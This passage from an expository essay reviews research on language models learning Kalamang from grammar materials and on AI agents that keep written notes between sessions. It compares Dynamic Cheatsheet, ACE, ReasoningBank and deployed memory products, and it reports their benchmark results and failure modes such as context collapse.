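Aycock and colleagues built prompts from a few similar sentences that were more than 100 times shorter than the whole book. These prompts gave better translations into Kalamang and almost equally good ones into English. Their length suits a tree of short-lived workers, because a person can read the 850 words of a prompt in a few minutes, while the book's 99,600 would take most of a working day. But 850 words is still 85 times the ten words that Saunders worked out for a low-bandwidth worker.

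Similar sentences show how words fit together, but they can also mislead. One test sentence means "The beach at Kambur is long". Given a few similar sentences, Gemini translated most of the words but got "The one on the beach is tall". The retrieval had found sentences that matched the test sentence's individual words but not its structure.

Ravikumar and colleagues' system takes more account of grammar when it chooses rules. It scores each rule by how closely its meaning matches the sentence, with a weight of 0.7, and by how many of its grammatical labels match, with a weight of 0.3, then takes the five highest-scoring rules. The team guessed the weights and didn't try to improve them. Before the system can match labels, a person or program also has to analyse the sentence, a step that Pei and colleagues' models failed to learn.

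Workers could instead search for what they need. *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (2026) describes agents that answer questions about a language's grammar. They have separate tools for finding passages in a grammar book and for searching analysed example sentences, so they can check whether the examples support what the linguist wrote. At each step, an agent must cite the passages and sentences that support its decision. A tree that kept such citations would be easier to correct, because a mistake about *-et* could be traced to the passage that a worker had misread.

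### What the workers bring with them

The same materials help some models much more than others. When Aycock and colleagues gave the short prompts of similar sentences to Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, it scored 15.0 for translation into Kalamang, while Gemini had scored 38.9. Neither model had prior knowledge of Kalamang, but Gemini was better at using the material in its prompt, an ability already in its weights.

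Šnajdr and colleagues showed that models can acquire some of this ability from other languages. They trained a Qwen3 model with four billion weights by reinforcement learning, rewarding good translations in 11 languages other than Kalamang. Its chrF score for translation into Kalamang then rose from 25.6 to 34.6 with the full prompt. It scored only 16.9 without the materials, so the training had improved its use of a dictionary and examples, not its knowledge of Kalamang. Given the Kalamang for "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold", a model trained with the materials produced "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold", while a model trained and tested without them produced "Rustam sees and hears the sound".

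Training the same model to copy correct translations worked better for the languages in the training data and their close relatives. It improved Kalamang less, to 28.6, and made the model far worse than before on four other unfamiliar languages. A tree whose workers had learned from examples of good translation could therefore translate French well but still be bad at learning an unfamiliar language.

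Knowledge of particular languages also helps a model, though it sometimes misleads it. Without materials, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 22.3 on Tuatschin, a Swiss dialect related to better-documented varieties of Romansh, but only 11.3 on Kalamang. In Kalamang, Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised the borrowed word *fiber* without help, but it translated *Camat* as "the District Officer", its meaning in Indonesian, when in that sentence it was somebody's name.

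These models were trained on far more language than any person encounters, so the experiments show at most that rules and a few examples can replace exposure to one more language, not exposure to language in general. Workers who had never seen an object marker would need several more explanations before they could translate *lengetat*, and each explanation would have to fit in a shift.

Training a network on the same material, as Dai had suggested, gave mixed results. Aycock and colleagues trained a small translation model on the book's example sentences for about an hour on one graphics chip. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang and 28.6 into English, matching Gemini with the whole book in one direction and scoring lower in the other. Training Gemini itself on the sentences worked much less well than putting them in the prompt. Ravikumar and colleagues found the same with a later Gemini model. Training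 it on the book's real sentences gave a score of only 12.7 from Kalamang into English. Their best set of artificial sentences raised this to 21.5, still below the 27.8 the model scored when given sections of the book to read.

For Tuatschin, by contrast, training on real sentences worked better than reading the grammar. Results may depend heavily on how the material is prepared. *SIEVE* (2026) divides the Kalamang materials into groups of words, single rules and example sentences before training a model on them. A tree would need similar units for its notes, and it should keep the examples even after drawing rules from them.

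Visser had already done the hardest learning before any of these models read the grammar book. This meant deciding that *-et* was two different endings, finding sentences that distinguished them and writing down the difference. The agents in *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* have tools for inferring patterns without a grammar book, but they start from sentences in which a linguist has already divided and labelled every word. A tree that started from untranslated recordings would have to make those divisions itself and check uncertain ones with Kalamang speakers.

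## AI agents that keep written lessons

The models that translated Kalamang had the notes of a linguist who had already learned the language. AI agents doing ordinary work have to write their own notes, because a model with fixed weights retains nothing else between sessions.

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) compares this with teaching the saxophone through written instructions. Normally a child blows into the instrument, hears how it sounds and adjusts. Here, the pupil gets one attempt and has to leave at the first mistake. The teacher writes detailed instructions about what went wrong, and the next pupil reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. When that pupil fails, the teacher improves the instructions for the next one. Patel thinks that no child would learn to play like this, and that users have no other way to teach a language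 model.

He had spent over a hundred hours getting models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays for his podcast, and he rated them five out of ten. Within a session, the model's suggestions could become good after he replaced a bad paragraph with his own, but the next session started from nothing. Claude Code summarizes long sessions, but afterwards it would often undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

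### How much the next pupil already knows

The saxophone is a hard case for notes because playing depends on breath and fingers, which no text can train. Patel expects summaries to work better in software engineering, where most of the work is text. The analogy also assumes that the pupils are beginners. A clarinettist who read a page about the saxophone's fingering could probably play a tune the same day. How well notes work for a model therefore depends on whether it already has related skills, as the clarinettist does, or is a beginner at the task.

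*Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* argues that continual learning, meaning learning while a system is in use, doesn't matter for the current path of AI progress. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Dwarkesh Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful. *The next paradigm*, an essay on Patel's website, sets out the optimists' case. Models learn about a million times less efficiently than people during training, but developers pay for training only once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. If enough training produces a model that learns quickly within a session, the inefficiency hardly matters.

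Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives another reason for doubt. AI companies were buying practice environments from a supply chain of firms, so that models could learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Models that learned on the job as people do wouldn't need to practise each skill beforehand. Patel expected some company to release an early form of continual learning in 2026, but thought that matching people at it might take another five to ten years. In June he had given AI an even chance of being able by 2032 to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

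*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that a model with fixed weights can use its context only to choose among explanations it can already represent. In a field that is really new to the model, the right explanation may be far outside that set, in which case a longer context wouldn't help. On this view, the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to take the steps and change the weights. The objection applies to written lessons, which are meant to let short-lived workers skip those steps.

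### From an attempt to a lesson

Most systems that learn through notes repeat the same few steps. Suppose that an agent has to split an $80 cable bill between its user and three roommates:

- Attempt: the agent reads its notes, then asks each roommate for $26.67.
- Feedback: a test reports that the amounts are wrong.
- Reflection: a model call reads the record and works out that the agent forgot to count the user.
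- Edit: another call adds the note "Divide the bill by the number of roommates plus one".
- Next attempt: a new session starts with that note and a different bill.

The feedback can be a correct answer, an error message from a program, or only the model's opinion of its own work. Saunders similarly proposed that a tree revise its background knowledge after a complaint.

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, write the loop as two model calls:

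yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Gen answers question xᵢ using the notes Mᵢ. Cur then writes new notes from the old notes, the question and the answer. This is the loop from meta-execution, with the notes as the agent's state. Cur gets no feedback on whether the answer was right, so it has to assess that itself.

### A program worth saving

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 such puzzles with a plain prompt and 99% when it kept notes. Early in the series, it wrote a Python program that tried every combination and saved the program for later puzzles. Four numbers have at most 24 orders, 64 choices of operators and five ways to place the brackets, so the program has to check at most 7,680 expressions.

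Suzgun and colleagues ran several comparisons to find out what the notes contributed. One gave the model fuller instructions, which explained how to approach problems and run Python code, but left the notes empty. Another pasted in the most similar earlier questions with the model's answers. The last column of the table combines notes with this kind of retrieval, and the model updates its notes before answering. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

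| | Plain prompt | Fuller instructions, no notes | Earlier answers pasted in | Notes | Notes and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Game of 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Completing equations, GPT-4o | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Completing equations, Claude | 44.8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 100 | 97.8 |
| AIME 2020–24, GPT-4o | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 20.3 | 24.8 |
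| AIME 2020–24, Claude | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| Engineering questions, GPT-4o | 53.2 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 44.0 | 51.2 |

Much of the improvement came from the fuller instructions. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, Claude gained 33.9 points in total, 23.4 of them with the instructions alone. GPT-4o gained almost nothing on the AIME from notes. On the 2024 questions, Claude went from 7 right answers out of 30 (23%) to 15 (50%), and it got 11 with the instructions and no notes.

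Claude kept working through Game of 24 puzzles by hand, so it never had a good program to save. Smaller models had a similar problem on harder tasks, because they produced few correct solutions to learn from. GPT-4o-mini's score on AIME 2024 fell from 16.7% to 13.3% with notes and retrieval. Notes also take more computation. Claude averaged 1,831 tokens per question on that test with notes, compared with 370 with a plain prompt.

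### How rewriting destroys detail

Dynamic Cheatsheet has the model rewrite its notes in full after every question. Suzgun and colleagues saw models write something like "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of repeating the notes. The next session then gets only that phrase, without the notes it refers to.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, recorded a much larger loss, which they call context collapse. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which agents do everyday tasks by writing code. After 60 updates, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's score was 66.7%. At the next update, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and the score fell to 57.1%, below the agent's score of 63.7% without notes.

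Repeated rewriting can also lose notes gradually. Suppose an agent has 500 notes and each full rewrite has a 1% chance of dropping any one of them. After 60 rewrites, about 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, of the notes survive. If each update rewrites just one note, with the same 1% risk, 60 updates lose fewer than one note on average. In a related problem, searches for better prompts drift towards short, general advice. Zhang and colleagues describe a search that kept producing "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which adds little for a model that already knows what unit tests are for.

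The ACE system stores notes as separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed. One model call attempts the task and marks the entries that were useful or misleading. Another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third writes them as short new entries. Ordinary software adds these to the list and removes near-duplicates, so no model has to copy out the whole list. The counts are a rough form of credit assignment because they show which entries keep misleading the agent. Several calls can also draw lessons from different attempts in parallel, which suits a tree of workers better than a chain of rewrites does.

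When Zhang and colleagues removed the separate updates from ACE, its score on AppWorld's standard tasks fell from 76.2% to 67.3%, which eliminated most of its advantage over the agent with no notes. In meta-execution, a pointer to the 18,282-token version would still work, but a worker would have to notice that the new version was worse. Notes of that length would also take a person nearly an hour to read, so a worker with a fifteen-minute shift would need a way to find the relevant entries.

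### Notes with and without answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested ACE on two financial tasks. In FiNER, the model has to choose among 139 labels for items in financial documents. Formula asks it to apply financial concepts and do the calculations. Here the model, DeepSeek-V3.1, built its notes from training examples and then faced new questions. The AppWorld figures average several measures on standard and harder tasks:

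| | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| ACE with correct answers during learning | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE without correct answers | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |

On AppWorld, the agent did nearly as well without the answers because it could see whether its code had worked. On FiNER, notes written without the answers barely helped. When the model instead built its notes during the test and never saw an answer, its FiNER score fell to 67.3%, below its score with no notes.

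Occasional bad lessons did less damage. In another FiNER test, a model deliberately inserted harmful advice. The final score fell from 78.3% to 76.1% when it did so at one step in five, and to 66.7% when it did so at every step.

Learning the AppWorld notes took under three hours, compared with about 15 for GEPA, a method that searches for a better prompt. GEPA averaged 46.4% on the same tasks. In a separate cost study, the agent read about 366,000 tokens per task with ACE's notes and 172,000 without any. Much of this text is the same each time, and providers can charge less for text they have already processed. In a test with GPT-5.1, this reduced input charges by 82.6%.

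*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that uses experience to revise both its notes and its method of taking them. The paper reports that the system needed 4.8 times fewer trial runs than ACE to reach higher accuracy in training. Its notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task.

### Learning from failed attempts

An agent often works without anyone to check its answers. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), agents judge their own attempts and extract lessons from failures as well as successes. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. For a new task, the system finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

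They tested this on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. Synapse, one of the comparison systems, stores records of past attempts. Agent Workflow Memory stores routines that have worked. The last column shows what happened when the agent attempted each task five times and compared the attempts before writing its lessons, with the score taken from one attempt at random. Each cell gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of steps:

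| | No memory | Synapse | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank | ReasoningBank, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% (9.7) | 42.1% (9.2) | 44.1% (9.0) | 48.8% (8.3) | 51.8% (7.9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% (8.8) | 47.7% (8.5) | 47.6% (8.7) | 53.9% (7.4) | 56.3% (7.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% (8.0) | 42.6% (7.9) | 40.8% (8.9) | 46.3% (7.3) | 48.8% (7.2) |

On SWE-Bench-Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 34.2% to 38.8%, and its average number of steps fell from 30.3 to 27.5. The step counts include only the agent's actions, not the model calls that judge the attempts and write the lessons.

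Failed attempts improved scores only for the system designed to learn from them. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. The model that judged the attempts was right only 72.7% of the time, but results were similar with simulated judges that were between 70% and 90% accurate.

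The content of the lessons may explain why errors mattered so little here. In one example, the first version of the advice for finding a user's information was to look for navigation links. Later versions added checking identifiers, using the site's search and filters, and comparing the results with the request. This advice is sensible even if the judge was wrong about the attempt that prompted it, whereas a note that mislabels a financial item has no such general use.

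### Memory in deployed agents

By late 2026, written memory was common in deployed agents. AAIF's *Agent memory* reports that Claude Code and OpenClaw keep lasting notes in files, while other products save the state of a conversation or search a collection of documents. Anthropic also offers Skills, folders of instructions and programs that an agent opens when it needs them for a task, much as a worker in meta-execution opens a pointer.

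Mahes's May 2026 presentation, *Memory and dreaming for self learning agents*, introduced an Anthropic product called Dreaming. Separate agents review the records of past sessions, look for patterns and propose improvements to the notes, according to ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems*. Anthropic's system began with simple text files loaded at the start of each session. It now controls which agents can change what and keeps old versions, so a collapsed file can be restored. *Memory and dreaming self learning agents talk*, a summary of the presentation, reports that the Japanese company Rakuten saw 90% fewer first-pass mistakes with memory. That figure doesn't show how many of the mistakes a better prompt would have prevented.

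An agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, therefore recommends comparing it with an identical agent that loses its memory after every task. Lorica draws on research by Anthropic and on Continual-ARC, a benchmark that tests whether agents improve with experience. In one experiment Lorica describes, an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer model kept only ten and got much further. The newer model saved plans and rules it had tested, and left out information it could already see.

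A note can't help an agent that never reads it. In another of Lorica's examples, an agent framework had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but it automatically selected six entries from memory before seeing each task. When a puzzle came back and its rule was available, the six entries included that rule only 40 times out of 154. The one-day students could miss an old warning in the same way.

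Notes can also go out of date. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a test in which facts changed after the agent recorded them. An agent with no memory scored 0.31. An agent that only added notes scored 0.21, and one that kept the latest entry did no better than that. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers on long-running agents, which found that researchers had focused more on storing and finding information than on correcting or discarding it.

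### Changing the notes or the weights

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* observes that current models have two large memories, their weights and their context, but no way to move knowledge between them. It argues that methods for updating weights continually may be closer than people assume. For now, developers can either write notes during use or collect data and retrain the model.

GEPA runs a prompt on some tasks, has a model diagnose the errors from the full records, and proposes new prompts. It keeps several that do well rather than just one. Its developers compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes a model's weights. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, GEPA was 10–20% more accurate in the best cases and needed 35 times fewer runs. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) reports this advantage in certain scenarios.

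Biddulph and Carroll had found a similar saving in runs, but in their tests reinforcement learning eventually reached higher scores. Notes need fewer runs partly because they can draw on more of what happened in each one. If the only feedback from a run is whether it succeeded, each run provides at most one bit of information, so a thousand runs provide at most 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of plain text. A model that writes notes can read every error message. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, which also store patterns nobody has put into words, and with enough runs that advantage can matter more.

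Notes remain easier to correct than weights. A person who finds a false entry in ACE's list can delete it and leave the others alone, but nobody can reliably do that with a false belief stored across billions of weights. However, notes have no separate test, like the prior in Christiano's search for a predictive text, of whether a lesson is believable. A plausible mistake can therefore stay in the list for a long time if it rarely does harm.

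### A new skill, new facts or better use of an old skill

An agent that does better with notes may have learned a skill, picked up some facts, or become more consistent at using a skill it already had. In the Game of 24, consistency explains the gain. GPT-4o could already program the search, since it wrote its first solver before its notes contained one. But with fuller instructions and no notes, it solved only 19% of the puzzles, because it often didn't try using a program. With the notes, it had a reminder to use one on every puzzle.

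ACE's financial tasks help show how much new facts contribute. Providing correct answers raised the gain on FiNER from 0.4 to 7.6 points, so the answers must have supplied something the model lacked, probably the conventions for choosing among the 139 labels. When a weaker model drew the lessons, the score was still 76.6%, which suggests that the answers mattered more than the note-writer's insight. On Formula, the model gained 15.5 points without answers and 18 with them, so most of that gain probably came from applying familiar methods more reliably.

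The AppWorld score doesn't separate the effect of learning facts about the environment from the effect of learning good general habits. A set of AppWorld instructions in the appendix to *Agentic Context Engineering* gives the folder where bills are stored, a fact about that simulated computer. The instructions also remind the agent to count the user when dividing a bill, which any current model can do, and tell it to describe the payment as "I paid for cable bill", which is wrong for any other kind of bill. ReasoningBank's tasks have the same limitation, because the agent returns to the same websites and a lesson can combine a fact about one site with a good general habit.

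If the notes contained a complete skill, a weaker model should gain about as much from them as the stronger model that wrote them. Suzgun and colleagues gave one model's notes to another and got mixed results. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* reports that its notes lost 4–7% less performance than notes from other methods when moved from strong models to weak ones, but they still lost some. The notes seem to depend partly on the abilities of the model reading them.

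To show that an agent has learned a new skill, researchers would need a task that the model fails even when it is given the relevant facts and told which approach to use. The agent would then have to improve over many sessions and solve problems it had not seen, while a copy without memory did not improve. The main experiments with Dynamic Cheatsheet, ACE and ReasoningBank didn't meet all of these conditions. Learning Kalamang without Visser's grammar could be such a test.
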